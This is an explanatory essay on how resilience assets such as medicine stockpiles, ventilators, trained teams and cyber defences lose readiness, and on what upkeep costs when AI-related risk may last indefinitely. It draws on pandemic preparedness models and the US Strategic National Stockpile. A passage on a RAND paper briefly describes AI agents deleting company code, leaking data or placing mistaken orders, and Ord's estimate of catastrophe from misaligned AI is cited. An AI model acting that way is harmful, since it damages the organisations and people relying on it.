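# How resilience assets wear out, and what it costs to keep them ready for long-lasting AI risk

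## What resilience assets are and how they lose value

A resilience asset is anything built or acquired in advance to reduce the harm of a shock or speed recovery. Vaccine stocks, standby generators, trained rescue teams, evacuation plans and public health agencies are all examples. Governments, hospitals and utilities have long kept such assets to prepare for epidemics, floods and blackouts. More recently, governments, charities and AI companies have begun to pay for assets that protect against harm from artificial intelligence, including cyberattacks assisted or carried out by AI, pathogens designed with AI help, and breakdowns of automated systems that essential services rely on.

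Nearly all resilience assets sit unused until an emergency, and they lose value while they wait. Readiness measures how much of that value remains. It is the share of an asset's intended protection that the asset would deliver if an emergency came today. Upkeep is the recurring spending and work that hold readiness constant, including testing, replacement, retraining and revision. An asset bought without funding for upkeep starts to lose readiness on delivery, and the share it loses each year is its depreciation rate.

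### Resilience and prevention

Resilience assets limit the damage from a harmful event, while prevention makes the event less likely. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its patient records owns a resilience asset, because it can rebuild its systems without paying if criminals use AI to help them lock its files and demand a ransom. A developer that trains its AI model to refuse requests for ransomware, the software used in such attacks, is doing prevention.

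In practice, the line between prevention and resilience is less clear, because it depends on which event is being considered. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm along a chain: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Governments and companies can act on the first two links by changing which AI systems exist and who can get them. The paper calls action on the later links adaptation, which leaves the AI as it is and changes the society around it. Its example is spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to its victim. A company can hide its staff's contact details to discourage attempts, train staff to recognise the emails so that fewer attempts succeed, and plant misleading documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less. Hiding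 the contact details is prevention and planting the documents is resilience, but training could be either. It is prevention if the event is a break-in, and resilience if the event is a phishing campaign already under way, because it limits the harm the campaign does.

Official definitions of resilience are often broader. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, includes making shocks less likely, as well as absorbing them, recovering from them and adapting afterwards. Its examples therefore include screening synthetic DNA orders, which is prevention, along with medical stockpiles and offline backups. Funding announced for "resilience" may go largely to prevention.

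### Five kinds of loss

A water fire extinguisher that an office bought ten years ago illustrates five ways resilience assets lose value. It has aged physically, and some of its pressure has leaked past the seals. It also has a hidden fault, which is a failure in standby equipment that stays unnoticed until a test or an emergency. An insect has nested in the hose, but the gauge still reads full. The office has lost people and skill too, because the two employees who once practised with the extinguisher have left and a third has forgotten how to release the pin. Losing a trained ability through lack of practice is usually called skill decay. The evacuation plan on the wall is stale and directs people to the stairwell where the extinguisher hung before the last refit. Finally, the extinguisher is obsolete, which means that the threat or the surroundings have changed in a way that makes it unsuitable,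 even if it hasn't worn out. A year ago the office installed a kitchen with a deep fryer, and water spreads burning oil.

Each loss needs different work. Replacing old cylinders on schedule deals with ageing, but only an inspection finds the insect nest. A new cylinder does not help staff who cannot operate it, and servicing does not help with the fryer. Assets that protect against AI harm can suffer all five losses. An incident response team can lose members to better-paid jobs, its contact list can go out of date, and the backup it relies on can turn out not to restore. Obsolescence is a particular concern because AI is developing rapidly. Software that recognises the output of last year's image generators may miss this year's fakes even though its code has not changed.

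The extinguisher protects the office only if several conditions all hold, so moderate losses compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that after ten years there is a 95% chance that the cylinder still holds enough pressure, a 95% chance that no hidden fault blocks it, a 70% chance that somebody present can use it, a 90% chance that the plan leads them to it, and an 80% chance that it suits the fire. If these chances are independent, the extinguisher's readiness is their product, about 45%. Falling steadily from 100% to that level means depreciating by just under 8% a year. A new, tested cylinder would raise readiness to about 50%, while training the staff until someone could always use the old one would raise it to 65%. Independence is a simplifying assumption, because an office that skips inspections probably skips drills as well. Neglect would then be concentrated in the worst-kept buildings,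 while others stay close to fully ready.

Use and disposal are easy to mistake for depreciation. A health ministry that hands out its masks in an epidemic has to restock, but it has learned nothing about how fast masks perish in storage. Disposal is an owner's decision to give up an asset, for example by selling a generator or disbanding a team. That loss is deliberate and immediate, and it may be sensible if the threat has gone or the money would protect more people elsewhere. Throwing out expired vaccine looks like disposal, but most of the loss happened earlier, when the vaccine outlived its shelf life, the period for which its maker or a regulator has certified or shown that it works. Deferred maintenance, meaning repair or renewal that was due and that the owner has put off, falls between depreciation and disposal. The owner hasn't chosen to give up the asset, but each postponed service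 lets the decline continue.

Inventories of resilience assets miss most of this loss of value. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing how prepared a country is for AI-related risks through indicators such as the size of its medical stockpiles, its emergency response plans and how widely its organisations install security patches. The researchers acknowledge that the result describes one point in time while resilience keeps changing, and they often struggled to find current data when they tried the method on Australia. The size of a stockpile also doesn't show its condition, so a country could score well with vaccine that no longer works.

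### Whether the dangerous period ends

Depreciation matters more the longer an asset has to stay ready. At the extinguisher's rate of decline, an unmaintained asset would keep about two thirds of its readiness after five years, 45% after ten and 9% after thirty. An owner who expects the danger to pass in five years can reasonably buy once and accept the loss. That is no longer an option under indefinite exposure, a period of risk with no date at which protection can safely be dropped. The owner then has to pay for upkeep for as long as the protection is worth having. The value of the protection depends in turn on the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event occurs.

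Philosophers disagree about whether such a date can exist for the gravest risks. Toby Ord thinks it can. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) over the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest single source was AI that does not share human values, at one in ten. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries would be about 16%. The present period therefore has to be short, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. Ord calls the good outcome existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He thinks it is attainable because most of the danger comes from human activity, which humans can learn to govern. Protection that gets humanity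 through the dangerous period would then make a very long future possible. Keeping the risk low would still require lasting safeguards, so Ord does not suggest that all protection could lapse afterwards.

David Thorstad accepts the high risk estimates but argues that reducing the risk once is worth much less than people suppose. His 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from a simple model in which every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and there is no discount rate (the yearly rate used to mark down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones). The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or four centuries' worth at a risk of 20%. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains *f* × *v*, whatever the size of *r*, because everyone saved still faces the old risk in every later century. Removing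 a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century's value, and removing all of it gains one century's value. If this century's risk were 20% but the risk fell to 0.1% from the next century onwards, removing that same tenth would be worth twenty centuries. The enormous value people attach to one-time risk reduction therefore depends on the assumption that the dangerous period will end soon and a very safe one will follow. Thorstad has examined common reasons for expecting this, including economic growth and settlement beyond Earth, and finds them too weak.

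Protection still has value under Thorstad's argument. In the same model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century gains about 0.56 of a century, more than five times the one-time gain, although somebody has to keep paying for it. If Ord is right, a large effort now can have a lasting benefit. Upkeep matters more if Thorstad is right, because most of the value then lies in protection that somebody renews.

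Both arguments concern the survival of humanity. Most resilience assets guard against much smaller events, which may continue even if the largest risks recede. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) sets aside extinction and radical abundance to examine outcomes between them, such as AI agents that delete a company's code, leak its data or place thousands of mistaken orders with a supplier. He relies on Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that operators have no time to isolate a failure. AI agents would add speed and unpredictability to systems that already fit this description.

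Jackson writes that damaging incidents "may become a persistent feature of the environment". The "may" is appropriate, because his evidence is an analogy with earlier technologies and a run of recent incidents whose costs he calls relatively modest. He also hopes the risk will fall as the technology improves. Still, he thinks recurring AI accidents are likely enough that prevention alone will not do, and he urges infrastructure operators to preserve manual or older ways of working in case AI systems become untrustworthy. He concedes that maintaining these fallbacks alongside automation can have real costs. An electricity company would face those costs whether or not he is right about the risk.

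### Who is paying

Much of the announced money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the foundation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. It also expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion "in the years ahead" in AI resilience and life sciences together. Zaremba doesn't say how much of the $25 billion would go to resilience.

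The programme starts with biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Work on how models behave is mostly prevention. The biological part includes protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which are threat-agnostic defences because they work against a whole class of threats rather than one known attack or pathogen. Zaremba compares the task with the way societies learned to live with fire, through hydrant networks, professional fire departments and building codes, and he calls resilience "a permanent discipline". The comparison is apt because running a fire department consists largely of paying wages, holding drills and servicing vehicles. But his essay doesn't say how much upkeep would cost. At the start of October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's front page still linked to the essay for the latest on the programme.

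It is also unclear how much protection the existing efforts would deliver. Bengio and colleagues judge them "uneven and largely untested". They regard response procedures for cyber incidents as relatively mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content as nascent, and they find little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harm. An untested asset may still work well, but its readiness is unknown and any hidden faults have yet to be found. Apart from the foundation's pledge, the sums they list are small: $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, $10 million from Anthropic for research on economic effects, and up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute. By comparison, they put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024.

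In May 2026, three months after that assessment appeared, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model. In August, OpenAI chose 14 research and pilot projects on economic opportunity and social resilience from more than 400 proposals, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The projects run for six months each and share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's products. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so part of that money too is for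 prevention.

The largest of the newer commitments is for cyber defence. On 3 September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The offer goes first to American water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and non-profits. Much of it is a service, which, unlike equipment in a warehouse, can keep up with the threat for as long as OpenAI updates it. But a utility that builds its defences around the subsidised tools will have to pay for them itself or do without them when the subsidy ends.

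## The cost of upkeep when nobody knows how long the risk will last

A utility doesn't know when an attack will come or how many years it will need protection, so it can't plan around a known date as it can when a subsidy is due to end. It can still estimate the cost of protection from four numbers: the purchase price, the depreciation rate, the hazard rate and the discount rate.

### Holding readiness constant

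If a health ministry owns equipment worth *K* that loses a share *d* of its value each year, holding the stock constant costs *dK* a year. For example, $100 million of equipment that depreciates at 5% a year needs $5 million a year of repair and replacement. *Choosing between adaptation and prevention with an increasing probability of a pandemic* (Berry and Finnoff, 2016) models pandemic preparedness this way, with government investment adding to the stock and depreciation reducing it. Underfunding can be hard to notice because a ministry that gets only $3 million a year will still buy equipment while its $100 million stock shrinks towards $60 million, the level at which 5% depreciation equals $3 million.

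When an asset works only if several conditions all hold, its separate rates of loss add up. The office fire extinguisher's total rate of loss was nearly 8% a year, of which about 3.6 percentage points came from lost skill, 2.2 from obsolescence and only 0.5 from physical ageing. The formula *dK* gives a minimum cost because it leaves out running costs such as warehouse rent and electricity, which the owner pays even if nothing depreciates.

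Upkeep that continues for ever has a finite present cost when future payments are discounted: at a discount rate of *r*, paying *dK* a year costs *dK*/*r*. At 3%, the ministry's $5 million a year comes to $167 million, on top of the $100 million purchase. If the equipment depreciated at 20% a year, upkeep would come to $667 million. Permanent upkeep costs more than the purchase whenever the depreciation rate is higher than the discount rate.

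### Buying once

An owner who never maintains an asset is betting that the event will come soon. If the event has a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that it has not yet happened after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and by then readiness has fallen to e^(−*dt*). Weighting the readiness at each date by the chance that the event arrives on that date, and adding up over all dates, gives:

expected readiness on arrival = ∫ *h* e^(−*ht*) e^(−*dt*) d*t* = *h*/(*h* + *d*)

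The same expression gives the chance that the event happens before the asset breaks down, if the asset works perfectly until it fails completely and failures occur at rate *d*.

| Hazard rate | 2% depreciation | 5% depreciation | 20% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 2% a year | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% a year | 83% | 67% | 33% |

Readiness when the event occurs can differ widely from these averages. At a hazard rate of 2% the average wait is 50 years, and an asset that depreciates at 5% a year would have about 8% of its readiness left by then. The 29% average is higher because the event sometimes comes early, when the asset is still in good condition. Half the time it comes after more than 35 years, when less than 18% of the readiness is left.

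Equipment that is worth buying is usually worth maintaining. Suppose equipment costs 100, depreciates at 5% a year and, if fully ready, would prevent losses of 1,000 from an event with a 2% annual hazard rate. At a 3% discount rate, buying it once without maintaining it brings an expected benefit of 200, for a net gain of 100. Maintaining it until the event raises the expected benefit to 400. Upkeep adds an expected 100 to the purchase cost, so the net gain rises to 200.

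More generally, if a fully ready asset would prevent losses of *D*, both policies pay under the same condition, *hD* > (*r* + *h* + *d*)*K*, because a dollar of upkeep restores as much protection as a dollar of the original purchase bought. Berry and Finnoff derive an equivalent rule: a government should keep investing until the yearly return on the last dollar falls to the sum of the discount, hazard and depreciation rates. The sum includes the hazard rate because their model stops counting costs and benefits at the first pandemic, so the likelier a pandemic is, the less time the investment has to pay off. The rule does not hold if repairs no longer restore protection, as with the water extinguisher near the deep fryer.

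### Goods that expire all at once

Owners of medicines and some other supplies count them as fully ready until the expiry date and worthless afterwards. If the shelf life is *L* years, the chance that the event comes before the product expires is 1 − e^(−*hL*). At a hazard rate *h* of 2% a year, that is 10% for a five-year product and 33% for a twenty-year one. The owner of the five-year product should expect to throw it away unused nine times out of ten. Tests of stored products can show that *L* is longer than the label says.

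The present cost *V* of buying a product now and replacing it forever depends on its price *P*, its lifetime *L* in years, and the annual discount rate *r*. The owner pays *P* today and faces the same costs again in *L* years, so *V* = *P* + e^(−*rL*)*V*, which gives *V* = *P*/(1 − e^(−*rL*)). At a 3% discount rate, *V* is 7.2 times the purchase price for goods that last five years and 2.2 times for goods that last twenty. Spread evenly over time, that is about 22% of the price each year for the five-year product and 7% for the twenty-year one. For a buyer who needs permanent protection, the twenty-year product costs less overall at up to 3.2 times the price of the five-year one, provided that it stays useful for the full twenty years.

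### A durable asset or a cheap one

The same arithmetic can help in choosing between two kinds of protection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a water company wants to detect intruders in its control network and has two equally protective options. Asset A is its own monitoring equipment, which costs 100 to buy and 2 a year to maintain. Asset B is a contracted service, which costs 10 to set up and 12 a year. The table shows their total costs at a 3% discount rate, and the cost of A if the company also has to make up for a 10% loss to obsolescence every year.

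| Length of exposure | Asset A | Asset B | Asset A with 10% obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 109 | 66 | 156 |
| 10 years | 117 | 114 | 204 |
| 30 years | 140 | 247 | 337 |
| Indefinite | 167 | 410 | 500 |

Without obsolescence, A costs 90 more to buy than B and saves 10 a year. The savings cover the extra purchase cost after nine years without discounting, or about 10.5 years with it. A is therefore cheaper than B only if the exposure lasts longer than about 10.5 years.

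The company can make this choice without knowing when the danger will end. Suppose the danger has a constant chance *q* each year of ending for good, after which the company stops paying. This affects expected costs in the same way as adding *q* to the discount rate *r*. The two assets cost the same when *r* + *q* is 11.1%. At a 3% discount rate, that means a *q* of about 8%, or a danger that lasts 12 years on average. If the average is 20 years, A is cheaper, with an expected cost of 125 against 160 for B. If it is ten years, B is cheaper, at 102 against 115. B is also easier to abandon, so a company that expects to know much more in three years could use the service until then for about 44 and decide afterwards whether to buy the equipment.

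Calculations like these support a common argument that long exposure favours durable assets. It has four premises:

1. The owner has to keep the asset ready for as long as the danger lasts, so upkeep counts as well as the price.
2. The danger will last a long time, perhaps indefinitely.
3. Durable assets cost more to buy but less to keep up each year.
4. Over a long enough period, the yearly savings outweigh the higher price.

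Durable assets don't always cost less to keep up, because they can become obsolete before they wear out. A's upkeep of 2 a year covers wear but not the protection lost as intruders change their methods. If a tenth of the equipment's protection becomes obsolete each year and the company must replace it at the original price, upkeep rises from 2 to 12. A then costs as much per year as B, and the company never recovers the extra 90 it paid at the start. If exposure continues indefinitely, A loses its advantage once obsolescence passes about 7.3% a year.

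B is still cheaper than A if it becomes obsolete at the same rate. Losing 10% of a set-up worth 10 adds only 1 a year to B's upkeep, which brings its indefinite cost to 443, compared with 500 for A. An owner with little capital tied up in an asset loses little when the threat changes. The service provider will have to update its own equipment and could raise its charge, but it can spread the cost of that work over many customers.

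So the argument holds for assets that depreciate slowly, whatever the cause. A concrete flood wall may qualify, while equally durable electronics may not. How quickly AI progress makes particular defences obsolete has to be measured.

The premise about savings over time also fails if the discount rate is above 11.1%, because B is then cheaper however long the danger lasts. But rising wages can favour A. If B consists mostly of people whose pay rises 1.5% a year faster than other prices, the cost of keeping it indefinitely roughly doubles to 810.

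### Two models with real figures

*Investing to Both Prevent and Prepare for COVID-XX* (Berry, Horan and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to pandemics, estimating how much the United States should invest in testing capacity, health workers, protective equipment, hospital beds and information sharing before the next outbreak. It treats these as a single stock of capital that improves ordinary healthcare, makes a pandemic less likely and reduces the damage if one occurs. The government should keep adding to the stock until the yearly returns from these three benefits on the last dollar sum to 8%. This is the sum of a 3% discount rate and an assumed 5% depreciation rate, so replacing worn-out capital accounts for more than half of the required return.

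Their best plan starts with an immediate investment of $511 billion and builds the stock up to a steady $829 billion. At 5% depreciation, upkeep would cost about $26 billion a year on the initial stock and about $41 billion a year at the steady level. The steady level is for a future in which the background hazard (the yearly chance of a pandemic without any protective capital) has risen from 10% to 40%, as they assume it will.

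Berry and colleagues expect the plan to bring a net gain of $10.4 trillion, or $12.55 for "each dollar spent". That ratio equals $10.4 trillion divided by $829 billion, so it appears to measure the gain per dollar of capital held. Total spending would be much higher, because replacing $41 billion of capital every year forever would cost about $1.4 trillion in today's money. The net gain already allows for investment costs, so the expected gain doesn't change, but a finance ministry that budgeted only $829 billion would fall far short.

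The last part of the build-up also adds relatively little. By the researchers' own comparison, stopping at $595 billion would give up about 3% of the gain, or roughly $330 billion, and save about $12 billion a year in upkeep. Making the same capital twice as effective at preventing pandemics would save more, lowering the best steady stock to $531 billion and yearly upkeep to about $27 billion.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, consider a narrower asset, spare capacity to make vaccines. Their programme would install capacity for 24 billion vaccine courses a year, so that the world could vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new pandemic. A third of the capacity is for mRNA vaccines and costs $1.50 per course of annual capacity. The rest is for other types and costs $3, which brings the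 total to $60 billion up front. They assume 8% depreciation, so upkeep is $4.8 billion a year, which they round to $5 billion.

Over time, upkeep costs more than the factories. The researchers' distribution of past epidemics implies about a 1.5% chance each year of a pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19. At their 4% discount rate, maintaining the capacity until such a pandemic arrives has an expected present cost of about $87 billion. Yet they put the expected cost of the entire programme, including spending during the pandemic, at $50 billion, because they assume that renting the capacity to drug companies between pandemics would recover 70% of the purchase and upkeep costs.

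The assumed rental income is worth roughly $100 billion and looks optimistic. The new capacity would come on top of what ordinary vaccination needs, and Glennerster and colleagues note reports that owners were shutting mRNA capacity as demand for Covid-19 vaccines fell. They estimate that the programme would bring a net gain of $504 billion over waiting until a pandemic begins, and without any rental income the gain would still be about $400 billion. Renting also keeps factories in regular use, which makes them less likely to fail when they are needed. During Covid-19, cross-contamination ruined one company's attempt to supply vaccine from reserve capacity.

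Both models concern pandemics, so their dollar figures do not measure the price of protection against AI. Their method still applies to AI. Their reliance on everyday use also applies, because an asset that earns money or saves lives between emergencies costs less, on balance, to keep ready.

### Assumed rates and uneven decay

Neither team measured depreciation. Berry and Finnoff, who also used 5%, say they chose a rate "consistent with typical rates used in economic analysis". Glennerster and colleagues list their 8% as their own choice and test a range from 6% to 10%. The programme's net gain barely changes within that range, partly because the benefits are so large and the assumed rent covers most of the cost, so the case for buying protection can be strong even if the upkeep estimate is poor. Annual upkeep varies much more, from $3.6 billion at 6% to $6 billion at 10%. The American upkeep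 estimate is also sensitive to the rate. If the stock stayed near $829 billion but depreciated at 7.5% instead of 5%, upkeep would rise from $41 billion to $62 billion a year.

A single depreciation rate also has to cover very different assets. Berry and Finnoff's rate includes worn equipment, changing technology and drug resistance, and they note that hospitals may deteriorate faster in countries where maintenance is difficult. An average rate works for budgeting but can misstate how ready the assets will be if nobody maintains them. Suppose half of a stock depreciates at 2% a year and half at 20%. Holding the stock constant costs 11% of its value a year, the average of the two rates. But if nobody maintains it and the hazard rate is 2%, its expected readiness is about 30%, rather than the 15% that an 11% rate would imply, because the durable half lasts longer. The 30% figure assumes that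 each half protects people on its own. If both have to work together, the rates add up to 22% and expected readiness falls to about 8%.

The assumed depreciation rate can also change what a government should buy, but the models give opposite results. When Berry and Finnoff raise depreciation from 5% to 7.5%, the best mix shifts away from preventing pandemics abroad and towards limiting the damage at home. In the later American model by Berry and colleagues, faster depreciation makes prevention relatively more important. The difference probably comes from how they set up the investments. Berry and Finnoff separate capital for prevention from capital for limiting damage. Much of the return on prevention arrives later, once the hazard has risen, and capital that wears out quickly may be gone by then. Berry and colleagues use one stock that does both jobs, so a government cannot buy more of one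 without the other. Neither result should guide the choice between preventing AI incidents and preparing for them.

The estimate of the stock's size is also weak. Berry and Finnoff estimate about $6.5 billion of protective capital in total, less than a hundredth of the later estimate of $829 billion. The later estimate uses the same depreciation rate but covers much more, including American hospital beds and health workers. Berry and Finnoff also set the effectiveness of their capital so that the result would resemble the cost of past campaigns such as smallpox eradication, so their total is not independent evidence of how much protection is enough.

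Estimates of the hazard rate are no more certain. Glennerster and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at about 1% a year, while Berry and colleagues start from an overall hazard of 5% even with existing protection. They define a pandemic differently, but the gap matters when deciding whether to maintain an asset. With 5% depreciation and no upkeep, an asset's expected readiness when a pandemic arrives would be 17% at the 1% rate and 50% at the 5% rate. Assuming a constant rate may also be wrong. Berry, Finnoff and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Managing the endogenous risk of disease outbreaks with non-constant background risk* that spending on prevention has to respond as the underlying risk changes, and that failing to adjust it would be costly. AI capabilities change from year to year, so a fixed hazard rate for AI incidents is a simplification that makes the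 arithmetic easier.

These results also depend on the discount rate, which is partly an ethical choice about how much weight to give future people. Permanent upkeep at 5% depreciation costs 1.7 times the purchase price at a 3% discount rate, 5 times at 1%, and 0.7 times at 7%. A lower rate also raises the value of future protection, and in the vaccine model this outweighs the higher cost of upkeep. The net gain roughly doubles to $1,045 billion at 2% and falls to $328 billion at 6%. The discount rate has less effect on the water company's decision, where A overtakes B after 9.4 years at 1% and after 14.2 years at 7%.

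Real assets rarely decay smoothly, but the shape of the decline has little effect on average readiness when the event is remote. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, a product that expires after 20 years has a 33% chance of being ready when the event occurs, while one that fades by 5% a year has an expected readiness of 29%. The gap is wider at a hazard rate of 10%, where the figures are 86% and 67%. Where hidden faults are likely, readiness also depends on how often the owner tests the equipment.

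Obsolescence can be especially abrupt. Glennerster and colleagues account for the chance that better vaccine technology will overtake the reserve factories, but they include it in a fixed reduction in benefits that also covers other treatments that might limit the harm. The reduction doesn't grow as the factories age. For the water company, gradual obsolescence costs 10 a year. If there were instead a 10% chance each year that a new method of attack would make all the equipment useless at once, the expected annual cost would be the same, but the company would have to find 100 at short notice. If the new attack came in the second year, a fund built up at 10 a year would hold at most 20.

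## Stockpiles: expiry, testing and rotation

Buyers usually budget for replacing stored goods using the shelf life on the label. Many medicines last longer than that, so permanent protection can cost much less than replacing everything on its printed date would. The best evidence comes from the United States, which has kept a national reserve of medicines and medical supplies, now called the Strategic National Stockpile, since 1999. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the federal health department (HHS), runs the stockpile, which holds vaccines, antibiotics, antidotes, ventilators and protective equipment. The government didn't buy these goods with AI in mind, but hospitals would need many of them after a biological attack planned with AI help.

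### What an expiry date certifies

*Expiration Dating Extension*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines the expiry date as the end of the period during which a product should keep its identity, strength, quality and purity if stored properly. The length of that period depends partly on how long the manufacturer has tested the product. To extend the date of an approved drug, the manufacturer needs full long-term stability data from at least three batches. A drug can therefore still be sound on the day it expires, but further testing is needed to find out how much longer it will last.

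A product's certified shelf life can be much shorter than its real one. For example, the refrigerated Janssen Covid-19 vaccine had a certified shelf life of three months at the start of June 2021. As the manufacturer submitted new data, FDA extended this to four and a half months later that June, six in July, nine the following March and eleven in April 2022.

FDA treats the use of a product after its expiry date as unapproved, so a health agency may have to discard a drug that still works. However, FDA can authorise emergency use, and since 2013 it has had explicit power to extend the expiry dates of approved products that governments hold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear emergencies. It can also choose not to act against people who use an expired product, but they then lose the liability protection that usually covers emergency medicines.

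### Testing drugs to extend their life

The federal Shelf-Life Extension Program began in 1986 to avoid replacing entire stockpiles every few years. The Department of Defense administers it, FDA does the testing, and the agencies that own the drugs pay a fee. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Shelf Life Extension Program (SLEP)* (2011) describes how the national stockpile used it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the stockpile at the time, updated its inventory every week, and a defence medical board searched the list for drugs nearing expiry and proposed lots (manufacturing batches) for testing. CDC ranked the lots, and FDA chose which ones to test and asked for samples. CDC put a new expiry date on the whole lot if the samples passed, and had to remove the lot from the stockpile if they failed. A first test typically adds 12 to 24 months, according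 to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, and later tests can add more.

In *Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended Beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (2006), Lyon and colleagues analysed the programme's results for 3,005 lots of 122 drug products. FDA had extended 88% of the lots by at least a year. The average extension was 66 months, and the longest was 278 months, or just over 23 years. Different lots of the same drug could last for very different periods, so a stockpile manager can't apply the average to every lot and has to keep testing each one.

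An extension of that size would roughly halve the cost of permanent protection. At a 3% discount rate, buying a drug and replacing it forever each time it expires costs 7.2 times the purchase price if it lasts five years and 3.7 times if it lasts ten and a half, before storage and testing fees.

These results may not apply to medicines in general. The programme focuses on drugs that agencies buy in large quantities, such as the antibiotics ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, and on products with little commercial use, such as antidotes to nerve agents. Federal warehouses also store them under approved conditions, and the same tablets might not last as long in a hot ambulance.

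Limited laboratory capacity reduces the savings further. The inspectors identified 1,463 eligible lots that had expired between February 2007 and June 2010, and examined 17 of them, which covered every form of the 14 eligible drugs. FDA had tested eight of the 17 and extended them all. It had not accepted the other nine, so CDC destroyed them or returned them to their manufacturers for credit. FDA lacked the laboratory resources to test every candidate and did not normally test lots worth less than $10,000, which can be reasonable because a test may cost more than it saves. The inspectors chose the 17 lots by judgement, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the stockpile went untested. Still, CDC was discarding drugs without knowing whether they had deteriorated, and the record of tested lots suggests that many had not.

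In 2012 the stockpile stopped relabelling drugs whose expiry dates had been extended, because relabelling was slow and expensive, and staff couldn't send out a product while they were relabelling it. The boxes now keep their old dates, and the government announces the extensions online or in letters to health workers. This saves money, but in an emergency a nurse who opens a box of antibiotics that looks expired may not know that its date has been extended.

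The programme also excludes much of what stockpiles hold, because it does not cover vaccines or protective equipment and only federal agencies can join. *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that officials considered opening the programme to states in 2006 and 2007. A working group found that the extra cost would make this difficult. In 2019 FDA explained how states could have their own doxycycline tested, but so few did that it decided against issuing similar guidance for another product.

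### Respirators that filter but may not fit

An N95 respirator is a disposable mask that must seal against the face and filter at least 95% of test particles. Starting in 2017, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) collected about 4,000 of them from ten national stockpile sites to see how they had aged. The filters held up well, and CDC reported in its 2020 guidance on using stockpiled respirators past their shelf life that many still met NIOSH's performance standards, which include filtration.

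The results on fit were less reassuring. *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021), a summary by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, describes tests of respirators from one site. They had been stored for nine to 13 years, although their manufacturers recommended no more than five. Volunteers put each respirator on several times, and researchers measured how well it sealed. The stockpiled respirators met the standard required in American workplaces on 41% of 1,165 attempts, compared with 48% of 503 attempts for respirators bought on the open market.

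If storage caused the whole difference, fit depreciated by only 1% to 2% a year, far more slowly than a five-year expiry date implies. Storage may not be the cause, because some stockpiled models fitted better than the new ones, and the researchers could not tell whether changes in the straps were large enough to affect fit. The bigger problem is that new respirators failed more than half the time. Replacing old stock would do little for a health worker whom the model doesn't fit, so a hospital also needs to test the fit on its staff and offer alternatives.

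NIOSH officials told GAO that these tests can't extend a respirator's shelf life because they show only how it performs at the time of testing. Officials in one state or local health department said that, without guidance on extending the dates, health departments had thrown away large quantities of expired N95s after the 2009 influenza pandemic and now faced the same problem with those left over from Covid-19. Reusable respirators could reduce this waste.

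### Equipment that needs servicing

Ventilators last longer than most medicines, but they need regular servicing. In April 2020, when hospitals were running short, The New York Times reported that 2,109 ventilators in the federal reserve were unavailable. They were not ready for use until technicians had serviced them. A maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer, and a dispute had kept the new contractor from starting until late January.

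New York City bought 500 ventilators after drawing up a pandemic plan in 2006, but did not fund their upkeep. The manufacturer discontinued the model, and the city eventually auctioned the machines, ProPublica reported in 2020. California also lost its mobile hospitals because their upkeep was cut. Maintenance money might only have delayed New York's loss, because spare parts for a discontinued model become harder to find.

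Since then, the federal government has taken on a much larger maintenance bill. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an earlier audit of the stockpile, found that the number of ventilators had risen from about 19,000 in December 2019 to 158,000 in February 2022. Each needs servicing once or twice a year. ASPR planned a five-year contract to store, maintain, repair and deploy them at an estimated $111 million a year, or about $700 per machine. By GAO's totals, ASPR committed roughly $3.1 billion to ventilators during the pandemic, so the contract would cost between 3% and 4% of that each year. At a 3% discount rate, paying for it indefinitely would cost $3.7 billion in present value, more than the purchase, even if the machines never needed replacing.

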